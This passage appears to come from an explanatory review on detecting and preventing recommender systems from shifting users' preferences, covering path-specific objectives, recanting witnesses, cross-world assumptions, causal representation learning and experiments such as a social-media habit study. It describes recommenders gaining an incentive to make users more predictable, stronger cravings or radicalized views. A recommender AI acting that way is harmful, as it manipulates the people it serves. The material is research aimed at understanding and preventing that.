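| Policy baseline | They evolve as they would under a trusted policy | The trusted policy recommends topics at random |
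| State baseline | They follow a rule that the designer specifies | Each user's favorite topic becomes slightly more preferred at every step |
| Fixed state | They stay as they are | Preferences keep their starting values |

A policy baseline is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The fixed-state method covers the frozen-preference objectives described earlier.

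The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Clicking makes users more loyal, meaning they visit more often, and seeing a topic makes them more interested in it. Each recommender learns from its clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection favors recommenders that have made their users easier to predict. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

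Over 2,000 steps, all three versions of the path-specific objective slowed preference drift without much loss of accuracy, and the version with the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Rotating users among recommenders slowed drift at first but led to more drift by the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because the simulated users always grew more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed users the same topics more often. The researchers had written the simulation, so they knew the users' preferences and how these changed. The experiment therefore shows what the objective can do when the causal model is right, but not whether a designer could learn that model from real users.

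### What the designer has to know

To calculate the score for a real user, a designer has to know four things:

- which variable is the preference
- which arrows enter and leave it
- what the default action is
- how the same person would have fared under both the default action and the new one.

The designer's choice of which variables to mark as delicate matters because tastes and beliefs both affect clicks. If the designer marks only tastes as delicate, the app can still be rewarded for misleading previews that make users expect better articles. If the designer also marks beliefs as delicate, the app isn't rewarded for the better-informed choices that accurate previews make possible.

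The arrows in the causal graph are hard to establish because viewing may change tastes or only reveal them, as in the Netflix data of Zielnicki and colleagues. If watching sports only reveals an existing taste for sports, there is no arrow from viewing to taste. The action then has no effect through taste for a path-specific objective to exclude.

Choosing the default action is partly an ethical decision, so no experiment can show which default is right. Suppose the app must sign a user up for a month of either sports videos or science videos. The user now prefers sports, but a month of random recommendations would lead them to prefer science. Under the objective, the app chooses sports if the designer assumes the user's preferences stay fixed, and science if the designer makes random recommendations the default.

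### One user in two worlds

The last item on the list is a problem even if the designer can observe users' tastes and knows every arrow. Suppose the app has an old layout, which is the default, and a new one. Under either layout, half the users view sports and half view science, as if each had tossed a fair coin. Users come to like whichever topic they viewed. The app then offers another item on that topic, and a user clicks if it matches their taste.

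Two models fit this description. In model 1, the layout never changes what anyone views. In model 2, it changes what everyone views, so users who would have viewed sports under the old layout view science under the new one, and those who would have viewed science view sports.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter assigns either layout | Half view sports, all click | Half view sports, all click |
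| Experimenter assigns a topic to view | All click | All click |
| Experimenter assigns a layout and a taste | Half click | Half click |
| Experimenter assigns a topic and a taste | Users click if the two match | Users click if the two match |
| Path-specific value of the new layout | 1 | 0 |

The path-specific value combines what a user views under the new layout with the taste they would have had under the old one. In model 1, the two always match, so everyone clicks and the value is 1. In model 2, they never match, so nobody clicks and the value is 0. Every possible experiment gives the same results in both models, so none can show which value is right.

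The designer could try both layouts on the same user on different days. But the user might have viewed something else on the second day even if the layout had stayed the same, and the first day's viewing has already affected their taste. The designer would have to assume that neither matters to treat the second day as showing what the user would have done on the first day with the other layout.

The difference could affect which layout the app uses. If an alternative layout had a known path-specific value of 0.75, the designer should choose the new layout in model 1 and the alternative in model 2.

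### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this problem arises. It depends on whether the diagram contains what they call a recanting witness. This is a variable, other than the action itself, that meets three conditions:

- An included path leads from the action to the variable.
- An included path leads from the variable to the outcome.
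- An excluded path also leads from the variable to the outcome.

Viewing meets all three conditions in the app. The action affects viewing, and viewing affects clicks both directly, which the objective includes, and through taste, which the objective excludes. Such a variable is called a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it takes two different values in the same calculation. The calculation uses viewing's value under the new action along the direct path and its value under the default action along the path through taste.

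Avin and colleagues prove that if the diagram contains a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment do not determine the path-specific effect. If it contains none, and no hidden factor affects more than one variable, experiments do determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues appear to reverse this condition when they write that experiments fail if and only if there is no recanting witness. But they identify one in their own diagram, so their conclusion that experiments cannot determine the effect still agrees with the original theorem.

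Avin and colleagues give a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness, and researchers cannot find the answer by experiment. They can answer the same question about painkillers by experiment, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

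The proof uses two models similar to those in the coin example. In both, a treatment lowers the share of people with some trait from two thirds to one third. In the first model, the treatment removes the trait from everyone who had it and gives it to everyone who lacked it. In the second, it removes the trait from a third of people and leaves the rest unchanged. Experiments cannot distinguish the models, but the path-specific calculation gives the outcome a probability of 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second.

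Most recommenders that plan ahead will face this problem, because what people view today can affect both their later tastes and their later clicks. Farquhar and colleagues note that effects over a single time step are an exception, and Avin and colleagues note that linear models can also avoid the problem. If viewing and taste each added a separate amount to the reward, the designer could measure the two averages in separate experiments and add them. But in the coin example, the click depends on whether viewing and taste match, so the averages are not enough.

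### When the preference is hidden

A designer cannot observe taste and has to infer it from behavior. Researchers in causal representation learning study when data can reveal hidden variables and the arrows between them. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) explains that neither is identifiable without additional assumptions. It solves this by adding data from several environments in which something has intervened on the hidden variables.

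Such data help only if some things stay the same. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that the model must restrict which parts of the hidden mechanisms, and of the link between hidden variables and measurements, may change. For example, *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) requires the mechanisms to change enough between environments while the link to the measurements stays fixed. For the app, that link includes the rule by which tastes produce clicks. If users in one environment are more tired, or see a layout that favors clips, the link has changed, and the method may wrongly attribute the difference to taste. Assuming a fixed link is much like setting the noise to 1 in both week 1 and week 10.

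Even when these methods succeed, they do not label the variables they recover. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the usual goal is to recover the hidden variables up to their order and a reversible change of scale in each. For example, a method might give two numbers for each user, one that tracks their taste for articles and one that tracks their belief about how good the app's articles are. The designer would still have to decide which number is the taste, and whether a higher number means more of it or less.

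Other results are weaker. The method in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* may leave a hidden variable mixed with some of its direct causes. If users' beliefs affect their tastes, the recovered "taste" variable could include some of those beliefs. An app trained to ignore its influence on that variable would then get less credit for informing its users.

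Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, apply these ideas to recommenders, trying to separate the stable part of a user's preferences from the part that varies with circumstances, such as weekdays and weekends. They prove that, without restrictions on the model, different ways of dividing the two fit the same records, so it is impossible to tell which is right, however much data is available. Their method makes the division identifiable by assuming particular mathematical forms for the hidden circumstances and their effect on preferences. It also needs enough variation between users. For example, separating three normally distributed hidden influences, each with its own mean and spread, requires at least seven suitably different user contexts.

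The researchers tested how well the method recovered hidden variables from artificial data, for which they knew the true ones. The recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ones when contexts varied enough, and 0.55 when they did not. Recovery also got worse as the number of hidden variables rose from two to seven. On real records from Meituan and Yelp, the method predicted users' choices in new circumstances better than every method it was compared with. But nobody knows those users' true preferences, so good predictions cannot confirm that the method divided them correctly. The method also assumes that circumstances affect preferences in the same way after deployment, which may be false if the recommender changes how its users' preferences form.

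*Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (Lan, Kallus and Chou, 2026), a study at Netflix, shows what researchers can learn about a hidden state under a narrower assumption. It used viewers' earlier actions to estimate the probability that each was in a particular mood, such as looking for something new or wanting to rewatch something familiar, and then estimated how a new recommendation model affected viewers in each mood. For example, suppose the new model adds an average of 5 minutes of viewing among people who are 80% likely to be looking for something new, and 2.5 minutes among people who are 30% likely to be. If the effect depends only on mood, it must be 6 minutes for those looking for something new and 1 minute for the others, since 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 and 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5.

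In the real experiment, heavy users benefited from every version of the new model, while evidence of benefit was limited for less active viewers and those inclined to rewatch. But the researchers inferred moods from what viewers did before the experiment, so these results show how the effect differs between moods but not whether recommendations change a viewer's mood. Designing a path-specific objective would require knowing whether they do.

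### Assumptions that fill the gap

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer can calculate path-specific effects in a simulator. The designer runs the same simulated user twice, with the same random numbers but a different action each time, then combines the viewing from one run with the taste from the other. The answer is exact for that simulator. But simulators built from model 1 and model 2 would both match every experiment on real users, so the simulator contains an assumption about the two worlds that those experiments can't test.

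Statisticians who study mediation, the way an effect passes through an intermediate variable, often make such an assumption openly. Cross-world independence is the assumption that the taste a user would have had under the default gives no information about how they would respond to the new action with any given taste. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows how this lets researchers combine results from separate worlds. In the coin example, half the users like each topic under the old layout. If an experimenter assigned tastes under the new layout, half the users would click, whichever taste was assigned. Combining these results gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is wrong in both models.

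*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) says that this assumption is hard to verify and hard to justify from background knowledge. It also gives a practical example in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no other variable that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome.

When there is a recanting witness, researchers also need an assumption about how its values in the two worlds are related. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) reviews several. These assumptions lead to different answers in the coin example.

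| Assumption about viewing under the two layouts | Path-specific value |
|---|---|
| The new layout moves nobody from sports to science | 1 |
| What a user would view under one layout gives no information about what they would view under the other | 0.5 |
| None | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

The top row assumes that nobody moves from sports to science under the new layout. Since equally many users view sports under both layouts, nobody can move the other way either, so the value is 1. An experiment could refute this assumption by showing that fewer people view sports under the new layout, but equal numbers do not confirm it, because model 2 produces them too. The independence assumption in the middle row is implausible for most apps, since a sports fan will probably choose sports under either layout. Miles and colleagues make a similar objection about medical treatments.

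### Changing the question

A designer can avoid cross-world assumptions by giving each user a taste drawn at random from the tastes that similar users have under the default. Experiments can determine the resulting score, which is 0.5 in both models of the coin example. The policy and state baselines of Farquhar and colleagues similarly draw tastes from a forecast.

But random draws can mislead about how an effect works. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, argues that a measure of the effect through an intermediate variable should be zero if no individual has such an effect, and shows that measures based on random draws can be nonzero in this case. Suppose a new layout gives half the users a taste for sports that does not affect their clicks. The other half would click only if they had this taste, but the layout does not give it to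 them. The layout therefore changes nobody's clicks through taste. If the designer cannot tell the groups apart, random draws give the taste to half of the second group, and the layout seems to raise the overall click rate by 25 percentage points through taste.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) divides an action into parts that affect the outcome by different routes, so that a future experiment could test each part's effect. Suppose a thumbnail affects only whether a user clicks tonight, while the topic affects clicks only by changing the user's taste. The designer could then test all four combinations of old and new thumbnails and topics. The paper proves that this approach and the cross-world one are closely linked, except when there is a recanting witness. In the coin example, a single act of viewing affects both taste and clicks, so the designer has no obvious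 way to divide it.

### How wide the bounds are

Researchers can calculate the range of values that fits the data without assuming a relationship between the two worlds. In the coin example, let q be the share of users who would view sports under both layouts. Half view sports under each, so q can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the share who would view science under both is also q. The path-specific value is therefore 2q, which ranges from 0 to 1.

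The range is narrower when behavior is more predictable. If 95% of users view sports under each layout, at least 90% view sports under both, so the value lies between 0.9 and 1. A cautious designer could then choose the action with the best worst case.

In real studies, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed a trial that randomly assigned 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy to eat or avoid peanuts. The reanalysis covered the 530 infants whose skin tests for the allergy were negative at the start. By age five, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts had the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them, a difference of 11.8 percentage points. Breum and colleagues estimated how much of this benefit did not come through a particular change in the children's antibodies. With the usual assumptions,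 the estimate was 6.6 points. Without cross-world independence, the bounds were slightly below zero and about 25 points. With random assignment as the only assumption, they were −32 and 41 points.

Miles and colleagues found that even the direction of an effect could depend on the assumptions. They studied 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria and asked whether one drug combination led to more treatment failures than another because it affected how reliably patients took their pills. Side effects could influence both pill-taking and treatment failure. When the researchers assumed cross-world independence and ignored side effects, the estimated effect through pill-taking was small and negative. A different assumption about side effects made the estimate positive, but the data contained evidence against that assumption. When they did not assume cross-world independence, the range of possible effects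 always included zero.

### Removing the incentive without the right value

Farquhar and colleagues mainly want to remove the system's incentive to change its users, which doesn't require the exact path-specific value. In the theory they use, a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the diagram contains a path from its action through that variable to its reward. All three of their estimates replace the user's actual tastes with values that do not depend on the action, so the diagram for which the system is trained has no such path, even if the estimate is inaccurate. In the coin example, the app gets no credit for changing tastes whether the designer estimates the value as 1, 0.5 or 0.

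This is a good reason to use a path-specific objective even when the designer cannot calculate the value exactly. But a wrong value can still make the app choose a worse layout. If the designer uses random draws, the new layout scores 0.5, so the app picks the alternative worth 0.75, which is a mistake in model 1.

The guarantee also applies only to the diagram the designer has drawn. In the recommender simulation, loyalty was not part of the delicate state, so the recommender still had an incentive to increase it. If real users return partly because the app has made them crave its videos, an app trained this way would still have an incentive to strengthen that craving, which would appear as loyalty in the designer's diagram.

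An app can also change its users without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences in many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues deliberately define an incentive to influence people more broadly, to include such side effects.

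Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing. An app with a path-specific objective may show that content simply because the user is likely to click. If the user's views then change, the app will respond to the new views, just as the agent takes the short path once the person is in the river.

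## What further evidence can separate the explanations

Ordinary records of choices do not separate values from beliefs, biases and noise. An analyst can gather further evidence by changing the consequences of a choice, asking people what they expect, letting them restrict their own later options, or measuring how long they take to decide. Each method can rule out some explanations for a shift in behavior, but only if the analyst makes assumptions about how people choose.

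### The same values in two environments

Even an analyst who knows the planner can't tell from one environment whether a person likes an act for itself or for what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function contains n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The n missing numbers correspond to the future value the person expects from each situation.

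Behavior in a second environment can supply the evidence needed to separate the explanations. Suppose two users have the same values and choose by the logit rule with a noise level of 1. For both, reading an article tonight instead of watching a clip is worth r and leads to a discussion tomorrow worth b. One user gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 and picks the article 73% of the time, so r + 0.9b = 1. The other gives tomorrow a weight of 0.5 and picks it 55% of the time, so r + 0.5b = 0.2. The only solution is b = 2 and r = −0.8, so both users like the reading less than the clip but enjoy the discussion.

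Cao and colleagues prove the general result for people who plan ahead and choose by the logit rule with a known noise level. If two people share a reward function, and their discount factors or the consequences of their actions differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant. The difference is enough if any other change to the reward function would alter at least one person's behavior. The known noise level also fixes the units of reward, which Amin and Singh's experiments leave undetermined.

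When the two users discount the future at similar rates, small measurement errors can greatly change the estimates. If the second user gave tomorrow a weight of 0.88, an error of 0.1 in one of the measured log-odds would move the estimate of b by 5, compared with 0.25 in the example. Assuming the wrong discount factors also distorts the estimates. If the second user's weight were really 0.7, the same choices would imply b = 4 and r = −2.6. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that when an analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, the reward functions that fit may not include the true one. It recommends inferring the discount factors along with the rewards, which is easier when people's horizons differ widely. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the identification results to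 three people in three environments and finds that the added constant always remains unknown.

To study change within one person, the analyst needs both environments in the same week. The app could hold discussions after randomly chosen evenings in weeks 1 and 10, and tell the user beforehand which evenings these are. Suppose the log-odds of reading fall from 1.386 to 0.405 on evenings with a discussion, but stay at 0.386 on evenings without one. Neither less interest in reading nor more noise overall would explain this pattern. The user either values the discussions less or expects them to be worse.

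### Asking people what they expect

Survey questions can help with that last ambiguity. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) objects to the usual practice of assuming what people expect and then inferring their preferences from their choices, since many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices. He recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities.

Asking the user how likely an article is to be good can help separate a change in beliefs from a change in values. In the earlier example, choices revealed only the product of p, the believed chance that an article is good, and v, the worth of a good article. The product fell from 2.386 to 1.405. If the user reports a 60% chance in week 1 and a 35% chance in week 10, v stayed at about 4 and the user's beliefs changed. If they report 60% both times, v fell to about 2.3. The analyst can also check the assumption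 of rational expectations by comparing the reported chances with the share of articles that are actually good.

This works only if the reported probability is the one that guides the user's choices. Some people answer "50%" when they have no idea. If the user does this in week 10 but acts on a belief of 35%, the analyst will calculate v as 1.405/0.5 = 2.8 and wrongly conclude that the user's values changed. Paying people for accurate forecasts can encourage careful answers about facts that can be checked later. But Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, points out that payments can't be tied to a person's true tastes, because nobody else can verify them.

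### Choosing tomorrow's options today

People also reveal what they expect to choose when they decide which options to have later. Suppose that on Sunday the app lets the user set Monday's screen to show only an article, only a clip, or both. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows how to interpret such choices. If the user prefers the article-only screen to the screen with both, and considers the screen with both no better than the clip-only screen, they expect to pick the clip on Monday. If they expected to pick the article, adding the clip would make no difference.

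The analyst does not need a theory of how people form expectations, but the user must consider the screen with both items exactly as good as one of the single-item screens. Someone who expects to resist the clip but dislikes having to resist would violate this condition, as would someone who wants both options because they don't yet know what they will prefer. Both violations would show up in Sunday's choices, so the analyst can test the condition.

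Sunday's choices reveal what the user expects to pick on Monday, but that expectation may be wrong. On Sunday, a naive user finds the article-only screen and the screen with both equally attractive, then picks the clip on Monday. The analyst can detect this only by observing Monday's choices too. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if people choose consistently within each period, correct expectations have one further testable consequence. Removing an option the person will not pick leaves the menu just as attractive in advance. Mihm and Ozbek (2015), in *Dynamic Choice and Consistent Planning*, similarly measure how naive people are by comparing the rankings they expect to have with the rankings they later have.

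Menu choices also don't reveal what the user expects to pick if they are indifferent on Sunday between the article and the clip, because all three screens are then equally good to them. Mihm and Ozbek (2019), in *On the identification of changing tastes*, address such problems by assuming that some rankings stay the same when tastes change. For example, the analyst could assume that the user will always prefer a clip plus one cent to the same clip alone. With the cent added to the clip, the user prefers the clip-only screen to the article-only screen on Sunday. If they still consider the screen with both options only as good as the article-only screen, they must expect to pick the article.

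Even complete data on menus leave the central question open. On one reading of the user's choices, their tastes change overnight, so the Sunday self prefers the article and the Monday self prefers the clip. Gul and Pesendorfer offer another reading, in which the user's ranking is the same on both days:

1. having only the article
2. having both and picking the clip
3. having both and resisting the clip.

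On this reading, the user picks the clip on Monday because resisting it would be worse, and would have been better off on both days without the temptation. Both readings fit every choice, but a feature that locks out clips would help the user on both days if tastes are constant, and would help the Sunday self at the expense of the Monday self if they change.

Keeping options open is another kind of evidence. In Cooke's model, people learn how much they like something by trying it. Suppose a commuter knows the bus is worth 4 to her and thinks Uber has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. If she will walk to work tomorrow, she takes the bus today, because 4 is more than Uber's expected value of 3. If she will face the same choice tomorrow, trying Uber today is better. She expects 3 today and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 tomorrow, or 8.8 in total, compared with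 8 from taking the bus twice.

A commuter might take the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening only because she learned during the day that she would be commuting for more days than she had expected, and so had more reason to try Uber. An analyst who saw only her choices might conclude that her tastes had changed. Cooke shows that such reversals can partly reveal people's uncertainty about their own tastes. This interpretation assumes that she would only learn about her tastes from a first ride. If she thought the ride might instead give her a taste for Uber, she could have the same reason to try it and to keep the option open.

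### A field experiment on habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) combined several of these methods in *Digital Addiction* to find out how much of people's social media use comes from habit, where use today raises use tomorrow, and how much comes from self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

Between March and July 2020, the researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time on Android phones. The analysis covers 1,933 people's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

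The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. A quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, the app closed, and most of them could get more time only by asking for it, usually after a delay of up to 20 minutes.

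| Period (three weeks each) | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payments | −5 minutes |
| During payments | −56 minutes |
| First period after payments | −19 minutes |
| Second period after payments | −12 minutes |

The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were optional, but 78% of people with access still had limits in the last three weeks that would have reduced their original use. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access.

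To turn these effects into a split between habit and self-control, Allcott and colleagues use a model like Becker and Murphy's, in which past use builds up a stock:

next period's stock = ρ × (stock + use).

Each unit of stock raises use by λ. The 56-minute cut lowers the next period's stock by 56ρ and its use by 56λρ, which equals the observed 19. One period later, stock is lower by ρ(56ρ + 19) and use is lower by λρ(56ρ + 19), which equals the observed 12. Dividing the second equation by the first gives ρ = 12/19 − 19/56, or about 0.3, and λ is about 1.15.

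In the model, temptation is an extra pull toward use that people feel in the moment but don't count when they plan. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so if they removed all temptation and did nothing else, that is temptation's direct effect. Habit amplifies it because, in the long run, each extra daily minute adds 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43 to the habit stock, which adds 0.49 minutes of use, which adds to the stock again. The total effect is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about two, times the direct effect. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

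Random assignment makes it unlikely that the pandemic or differences between the groups caused these effects. After the payments ended, both groups faced the same incentives, so the bonus group's lower use must come from something the bonus changed. But the split depends on several further assumptions.

For the question of changing values, the most important assumption in Allcott and colleagues' model is that a single stock represents every lasting effect. They say that the persistence could also come from learning that people later forget, or from friendships that fade when neglected. Someone who spent three weeks away from Instagram may have discovered that they enjoy their evenings more without it. The experiment shows that a temporary change in behavior had lasting effects, but it does not separate changed tastes from changed beliefs. Ordinary purchase records have a similar limitation.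 *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) shows that a model of habit and a model in which people enjoy anticipating later consumption are equivalent unless the economist restricts the form of the utility function.

The assumption about limits is also questionable. If limits removed only part of the temptation, the true share is larger than 31%. If some people set limits because the survey guided them through the process, the share may be smaller. The model also predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as the habit weakens, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

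Finally, the model measures people's use against the preferences they have in advance. Someone who pays for a limit on Sunday and wants to remove it on Monday fits both of Gul and Pesendorfer's readings, and the experiment does not show which is correct. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 summary of the evidence by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports that short videos have become much more common since the experiment, so the size of the problem may have changed.

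Participants predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and correctly expected part of the cut to last. Someone who acts on that knowledge should start cutting down before the payments begin, because a weaker habit makes the bonus easier to earn. According to the model, participants should have cut their use by 16 minutes a day, but in the second half of the waiting period they cut it by only about 2. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about the habit but act as if they were not paying attention to it. This matters for Manski's proposal because people can report an accurate belief that has little influence on what they do, and an analyst who assumes that it guides their choices will misread their values.

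### Response times and gaze

The time people take to choose can help distinguish carelessness from a change in values. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random variation, until it reaches a threshold. If v is the average speed at which evidence builds toward the better option, a is the threshold, and the random variation has size 1, then the log-odds of picking the better option are 2av and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

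Suppose the user's threshold in week 1 is 1. Two explanations for the fall from 80% to 60% then predict very different decision times.

| | Threshold | Speed of evidence | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Week 10, if the value gap shrank | 1 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Week 10, if the user became hasty | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

A hasty user would decide about ten times as fast as before, while a user who now valued the options more equally would take slightly longer. If the layout biased the user toward clips before they weighed the options, they would also pick clips faster than articles.

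But the speed at which evidence builds depends on both the value gap and the user's attention. A distracted user whose values haven't changed can also have a speed of 0.20, and would then show the same choices and decision times as the user whose value gap shrank. A layout that steadily pulls the user toward clips, instead of giving clips a head start, would also lower the speed. If the model is right, response times can therefore identify haste, but not every kind of noise. Gaze records could show whether the user looked at the article at all, although people may look longer at an option because they are already about to choose it, as in Xing's reanalysis.

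### Asking people whether they changed

An analyst could also ask the user in week 10 whether they would have picked more clips in week 1 if they had known then what they know now. Someone who learned that most articles are poor should say yes, while someone who has stopped caring about articles should say no. But the answer depends on memory, and the choice-blindness experiments give reason to doubt it because participants sincerely explained choices they had never made.

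Asking part of the question in advance would be better. In week 1, the app could ask the user how often they would pick articles if only 35% of them were good. Suppose they say 60%. If they later learn that 35% are good and pick articles 60% of the time, their behavior matches what their earlier values implied, so we don't need a change in values to explain it. If they had said 80%, the new information alone would not explain the change in their behavior.

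This requires people to predict their own behavior well. In the social media experiment, people without either treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 4%, but they had just seen a record of their recent use and were predicting something familiar. The analyst also has to guess in week 1 which facts will matter by week 10. A match could be a coincidence if the user ignored the new information and came to like articles less for another reason.

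### Inferring biases along with values

An analyst can specify the biases a person might have and infer them together with the person's values, without collecting new kinds of data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people walking through a small town to find lunch. Each possible person has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a noise level and a degree of hyperbolic discounting, which may be zero. People who discount hyperbolically may be naive or sophisticated. The program starts with a probability for each possible person, calculates how likely that person is to take the observed path, and applies Bayes's rule.

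In one case, a person walking toward a vegetarian cafe passes a donut store and goes into it instead. The program infers that they are either very noisy or naive. If they are naive, they must prefer the cafe, since they set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. In another case, a person reaches the cafe by a long detour that bypasses the donut store. They may be avoiding temptation, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop that they wrongly believed was open.

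A person's inferred preference can differ from their most common choice. After seeing someone eat at the donut store twice and take the long route to the cafe once, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that they preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues take such agreement as support for their model, but 54% is barely more than half. Even close agreement would show only that the assumptions about people built into the program match those of the judges.

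The 0.59 depends on those assumptions and rises if the analyst considers high noise less likely beforehand. The program's noise setting runs from random choice to perfect choice, so it cannot represent someone who systematically picks what they like least. To apply the method to changing values, an analyst would also have to decide beforehand how likely a change in utility is compared with a change in beliefs or self-control.

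Another approach is to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan trained a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated agents with various biases. In one version, the network first learned from tasks with known rewards, and in the other, it started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Both versions assumed that an agent uses the same planner in every task. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's own errors could cancel the benefit.

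Schwarzer and colleagues (2025) also rely on examples with known rewards, but their method skips the planner and learns to infer rewards directly. Even if we knew a person's discounting bias perfectly, the reward function would still be ambiguous, as Skalse and Abate proved, so we would still need varied environments.

### Which assumptions can fail a test

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, so every method above must exclude some planners or beliefs to reach a conclusion. Some of these restrictions can be tested because they rule out certain patterns of behavior.

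In the method of Cao and colleagues, behavior in two environments can supply more numbers than there are unknowns in the reward function. With ten situations and three actions in each, the two policies contain 40 independent numbers. The reward function has 30, and behavior can reveal at most 29 of them because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behavior. Most pairs of policies therefore fit no shared reward function. Such a pair means that either the values differ between the environments or the analyst is wrong about the planner, the beliefs or the noise, but the test does not show which.

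Cao and colleagues also study people with constant values who plan toward a known end date. The way these people's choices shift as the end approaches is enough to identify their reward function if every situation can be reached after the same number of steps and different actions lead to sufficiently different future situations. As in the earlier example with four evenings, many patterns of choices fit no constant reward function. Such a pattern can reveal that something changed, but the change could be in the person's noise or discounting rather than their values.

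| Restriction | Result that would count against it | Rival account that the test cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function and a known planner in two environments | No reward function fits both policies | The person wants the opposite and always fails to get it |
| Stated probabilities guide choices | The person's bets do not match their stated probabilities | An outcome's worth to the person depends on which event occurs |
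| People foresee their later choices | Removing an option they will not pick changes how much they want a menu | Tastes are constant and temptation is costly to resist |
| A person uses the same planner in every task | A planner learned from some tasks with known rewards fails on others | The person makes different mistakes when nobody has set the rewards |

Predicting behavior under new conditions tests an explanation more strictly than fitting old records does. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers valued when taxes on new cars were very high, then predicted how people would respond to much lower taxes, which Denmark had hardly ever tried. If the government cut the taxes, researchers could compare the prediction with what people did. A wrong prediction would count against the assumed planner, the estimated values or the assumption that values stay the same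 when taxes change. An analyst of the app could similarly predict what users would do if autoplay were turned off.

No such test can rule out the reverse of a successful account, in which the person has the opposite values and acts against them, but almost everyone is willing to rule it out. People disagree much more about whether someone's plan on Sunday reflects their values better than their choice on Monday, and the choices on the two days cannot settle that either.
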